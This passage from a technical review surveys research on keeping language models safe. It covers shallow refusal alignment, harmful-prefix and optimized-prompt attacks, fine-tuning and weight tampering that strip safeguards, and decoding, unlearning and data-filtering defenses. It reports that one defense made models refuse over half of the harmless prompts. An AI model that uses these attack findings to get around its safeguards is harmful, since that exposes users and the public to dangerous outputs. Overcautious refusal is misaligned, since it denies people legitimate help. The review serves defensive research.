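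As a remedy, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples of the missing case, in which a response begins harmfully, for up to 100 tokens, and then turns into a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these together with ordinary instructions. When responses were started with 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the rate of harmful responses fell from between 42% and 57% to between 3% and 5%. Against automatically optimized prompts, the rate on the same 330 requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. General helpfulness fell slightly, with the win rate against a reference model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

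### Why training changes the opening most

Developers usually train on whole refusals, so it isn't obvious why the change should be largest at the start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how language models learn. The paper uses *autoregressive consistency* to mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction a text has already taken.

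In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the logit of the correct token is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y_t)}{\partial \ell(y_t)} = 1 - p(y_t)$$

In training, each target token gets a push equal to one minus the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, and one with a probability of 0.98 gets only 0.02. Before safety training, a base model rarely starts a refusal, so the first few tokens get a large push. After "I cannot fulfill", most of the remaining tokens are already likely, so they get a small one. DPO also trains the model to make harmful answers less likely, but once a harmful answer has begun, its later tokens are close to certain, so the gradient through their probabilities is small too.

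Lyu and colleagues prove that this pattern persists over many training steps. If the base model is nearly certain about later tokens and the learning rate is small enough, its predictions for those tokens stay close to where they started. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO but not PPO. For PPO, a separate reason is that harmful openings are rare in the model's own samples.

The evidence doesn't fully support the assumption of near certainty. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but leveled off near 0.5. By the formula above, a token at 0.5 still gets half the maximum push. The mechanism probably contributes to shallow alignment but seems too weak to account for all of it.

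It also suggests that a response can go wrong at any point, not only at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by placing harmful text partway through a refusal. They compared versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat further trained on ordinary refusals, on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, or with their own method. Their method tries 32 positions along each refusal, finds the one where a harmful fragment is most likely to lead to a harmful continuation, and trains the model to return to the refusal from there. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer after 50 harmful tokens.

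| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from the start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from any position | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Each recovery method did best on the kind of case it was trained on, so the table is weaker evidence of how they perform on cases that neither was trained on. On automatically optimized prompts, which provide some independent evidence, the newer method reduced the harmful rate from 34.5% in the original model to 2.5%.

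### Moving the decision later

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, accept that a short span of text can determine a whole response and try to choose that span themselves. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. They train it with reinforcement learning on conversations in which a harmful request emerges over several turns. Because they know which conversations are harmful, they can compute the reward with a simple rule that checks that the decision word is correct and that a reply follows.

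The KL divergence between the trained model and the same model before training, both given the same instructions, was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The first few tokens, which stood out in the 2024 measurement, no longer did.

On five sets of multi-turn attacks, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The instructions without training raised it to only 66.3% and 71.8%. General abilities hardly changed, but both models refused harmless requests much more often. On one test, the refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which seems to understate it, since both models refused more than half of the harmless prompts on this test.

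Moving the decision didn't weaken its effect on the reply. Overwriting the decision word could make the reply safer or less safe. The design therefore works best where the provider controls the instructions and the response format. The tests also replayed scripted attacks, which don't adapt to the defense.

### Decoders that act at every position

A decoder can in principle protect the whole response, but best-of-N doesn't do so automatically. If a response has to continue from a harmful opening, all N candidates do too, and the reward model may have no safe candidate to choose.

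Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, avoid choosing among finished candidates. Their decoder, SEA, represents a draft as a set of logits for every position and adjusts all positions at once. With $\ell$ for the logits of the whole draft, each step is

$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + \eta \, \nabla_\ell \left( \log p(\ell \mid x) + \frac{r(x, \ell)}{\beta} \right) + \text{noise}$$

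where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient points toward drafts that are more probable under $\pi^*$, and the noise keeps the procedure from always ending at the same one. With small enough steps and enough of them, this kind of procedure samples from its target distribution. SEA takes between 10 and 50 steps, so it only approximates $\pi^*$.

The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to 520 harmful requests. The unguided models are Llama 3 base models fine-tuned on demonstrations.

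| | Unguided | Best-of-64 | ARGS | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.0 | 43.9 | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 billion parameters | 50.8 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 6.9 |
| 8 billion parameters | 14.4 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Seconds per response (8 billion) | – | 7.3 | 63.3 | 9.2 |

SEA was the safest at every size and took only slightly longer than best-of-64, but used about 70% more memory. In one example that Yuan and colleagues examined, the KL divergence from the initial draft was spread fairly evenly over the response and was highest near the end. On 50 requests with harmful openings of different lengths, best-of-N did worse as the opening got longer, while SEA stayed about the same. With seven harmful tokens and the smallest base model, SEA's harmful rate was 86% lower than best-of-32's.

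Some of this improvement didn't come from the reward. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reward from SEA's updates, the smallest model's harmful rate still fell from 66.0% to 19.6%, which they attribute to random exploration from the noise. The results show that adjusting every position can be very effective, but they aren't a clean measurement of what sampling from $\pi^*$ would achieve.

Acting at every position can also damage harmless answers. *CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits of a model without safeguards from those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At full strength, it reduced harmful responses from 12.3% to 6.6%, but text quality collapsed. This is partly because the subtraction cancels whatever both models agree on, including most of what makes text fluent. Proxy-tuning avoids this by adding the difference between two models' logits to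 a third model's complete logits.

Hu and colleagues instead intervene only when necessary. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user while a guard model checks them. If the guard model finds a problem, the system deletes those tokens and tries up to five times to generate a replacement. It can use an existing decoder or have the model write a short criticism of its own answer and continue from there. Quality in the table is the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4o.

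| Method | When it acts | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Every token | 6.6% | 0.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | After an alarm | 4.6% | 49.6 |
| ARGS | Every token | 11.6% | 53.1 |
| ARGS | After an alarm | 6.6% | 56.2 |
| Self-criticism | After an alarm | 4.5% | 56.0 |

Waiting for an alarm improved safety and quality for each existing decoder. Users waited an average of 57 to 61 tokens per response, including the initial 40. This suggests that a decoder should be able to act anywhere in a response but needn't change every token, which agrees with the earlier finding that steering too many tokens can make responses worse.

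Changes to its input can also make a frozen model safer. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adjusts the vectors that represent a prompt's words until a moderation service gives the response a low harm score. The adjustments are so small that the vectors still correspond to the original words. On five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, this removed nearly every response that the service had flagged, usually within two updates. The same service guided the updates and scored the results, so the experiment can't detect harm that the service misses. Each update also requires several trial responses, which is a lot of computation for ordinary use.

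All of these decoding methods can protect users of a hosted service from a model's mistakes, but only while the provider runs them.

### When customers can fine-tune

A fine-tuning service lets customers change the weights. Qi and colleagues found that brief further training on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were in the first few tokens, as they were in safety training. Lyu and colleagues' explanation would predict this, because the opening is the part of a harmful answer that a safety-trained model gives the lowest probability, so further training pushes hardest there.

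Customers can also weaken a model by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary tasks, its rate of harmful answers rose to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries and to 15.4% after training on database queries. Training on mathematics problems had little effect, with a rate of 3.3%. A safety-trained Gemma model stayed below 3% after fine-tuning on each of the same three tasks, so the size of the risk depends heavily on the model.

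A provider can reduce this risk by changing how it trains. Qi and colleagues multiply the update for each token by a weight,

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + R_t^{\,b_t}}$$

where $R_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original safety-trained model, and $b_t$ sets how strongly to protect position $t$. They used $b_t = 2$ for the second to fifth tokens, 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for everything after the fifth. If training has already made a token ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.02 at the third position but 0.89 at the tenth. The model can keep learning the customer's task while its openings stay nearly fixed.

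With this change, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful rate of 4.6% after training on harmful examples, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. After training on conversation summaries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good. The change reduced performance more in mathematics, where accuracy after training was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Recovery examples helped less. They made the model's safety training more resistant to harmless fine-tuning, but harmful examples could still undo much of it.

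One advantage of guided decoding in this setting is that a customer who changes the language model doesn't change the reward model, so the provider can still use it to check every response. However, those responses now come from a worse model. If a customer's training raised the harmful rate to 88.9% on every prompt, best-of-16 with a perfect reward model would find a safe answer at most 85% of the time. For requests that the modified model never answers safely, the provider would have to block the response or use a different model.

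### When anyone has the weights

Once the weights are public, trained alignment takes more work to remove than a guided decoder, which takes none, but the difference can be small.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses against tampering. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model with a range of settings, and counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They rated responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for responses that were more compliant, specific and convincing. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without extra defenses reached 0.86 to 0.90. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about equally vulnerable.

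The study also included base models, and comparing them with the post-trained versions gives a rough idea of how much trained alignment remains after tampering. Under malicious tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 on average and the base model scored 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models scored higher than the base models, because they refused about as often after tampering but gave better answers. Post-training therefore left at most a modest obstacle, and sometimes it made the tampered model more useful for harm.

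Some defenses try to make the alignment itself more durable. One of the best known, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for staying safe through it. A published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst score 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's. But before any tampering, its score on the test of knowledge and reasoning had already fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18, partly because the model no longer followed the answer format.

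Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defenses, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against much weaker tampering. When tuned to resist it, a defense called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score after weak tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. After full-strength fine-tuning, all the tuned models still scored at least 0.82. These defenses may help against accidents and half-hearted attempts, but not against a determined operator.

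According to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but independent tests have found resistance to only several hundred.

### Erasing the representation

If DPO leaves the machinery for toxic text in place, then removing more of that machinery might make the change last longer. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, call their method REPO. Like DPO, it trains on a toxic and a nontoxic continuation of each prompt. A small classifier reads the language model's activations at every token and tries to tell which kind of continuation it is looking at. The language model trains to make the classifier fail while still predicting nontoxic text as before.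 Its objective is to minimize

$$\alpha \, L_{\text{keep}} - (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{classifier}}$$

where $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on nontoxic text, $L_{\text{classifier}}$ is the classifier's error and $\alpha$ sets the balance. If the final activations no longer differ between toxic and nontoxic text, the next-token probabilities can't differ either.

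The researchers compared REPO with DPO and with *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. They then trained each model a little further on toxic examples. The table shows average toxicity on prompts from a different source than the training data.

| Model | Method | Original model | After the method | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 |
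| GPT-2 medium | DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| GPT-2 medium | Circuit breaking | 0.513 | 0.332 | 0.678 |
| Gemma 2B | REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| Gemma 2B | DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| Gemma 2B | Circuit breaking | 0.486 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

On GPT-2, further training undid about 29% of REPO's improvement and 46% of DPO's. On Gemma, it undid about 15% of REPO's and 25% of DPO's. Further training on nontoxic text had almost no effect on REPO.

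These results support the idea that deeper changes last longer, since REPO altered the neurons most closely aligned with toxicity more than DPO did. But the models were small, the trait was simple, and the test was far milder than Hossain and colleagues' search for the most damaging settings. Even in this milder test, REPO lost part of its effect, so it slows the return of toxic text but hasn't been shown to prevent it.

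### Leaving the knowledge out

The most durable safeguard in these studies comes from filtering the pretraining data, not from alignment training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dual-use biology from the pretraining data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

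The filtered models continued to do poorly on questions about biological threats through 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens) of further training on related scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after pretraining. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, quickly lost its effect even without a deliberate attack, when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training didn't change the filtered models.

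Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it never learned if the prompt contains it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and supplied passages. The provider of a hosted model could handle supplied passages by controlling which documents the model can retrieve, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

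Filtering lasts longer because it changes the base model itself. Removing the decoder from a guided system leaves just the base model, and a trained model tends to drift back toward similar behavior as its alignment erodes. If the base model never learned certain facts, neither route recovers them, and somebody has to teach them to the model. In the formula for $\pi^*$, filtering changes the base distribution $p$, whereas RLHF and guided decoding both reweight a fixed $p$. Filtering can therefore protect either kind of system after a change of operator, but mainly against dangers that depend on specialized knowledge. It does less to prevent a model from insulting someone or encouraging a reckless plan, because neither requires rare facts.
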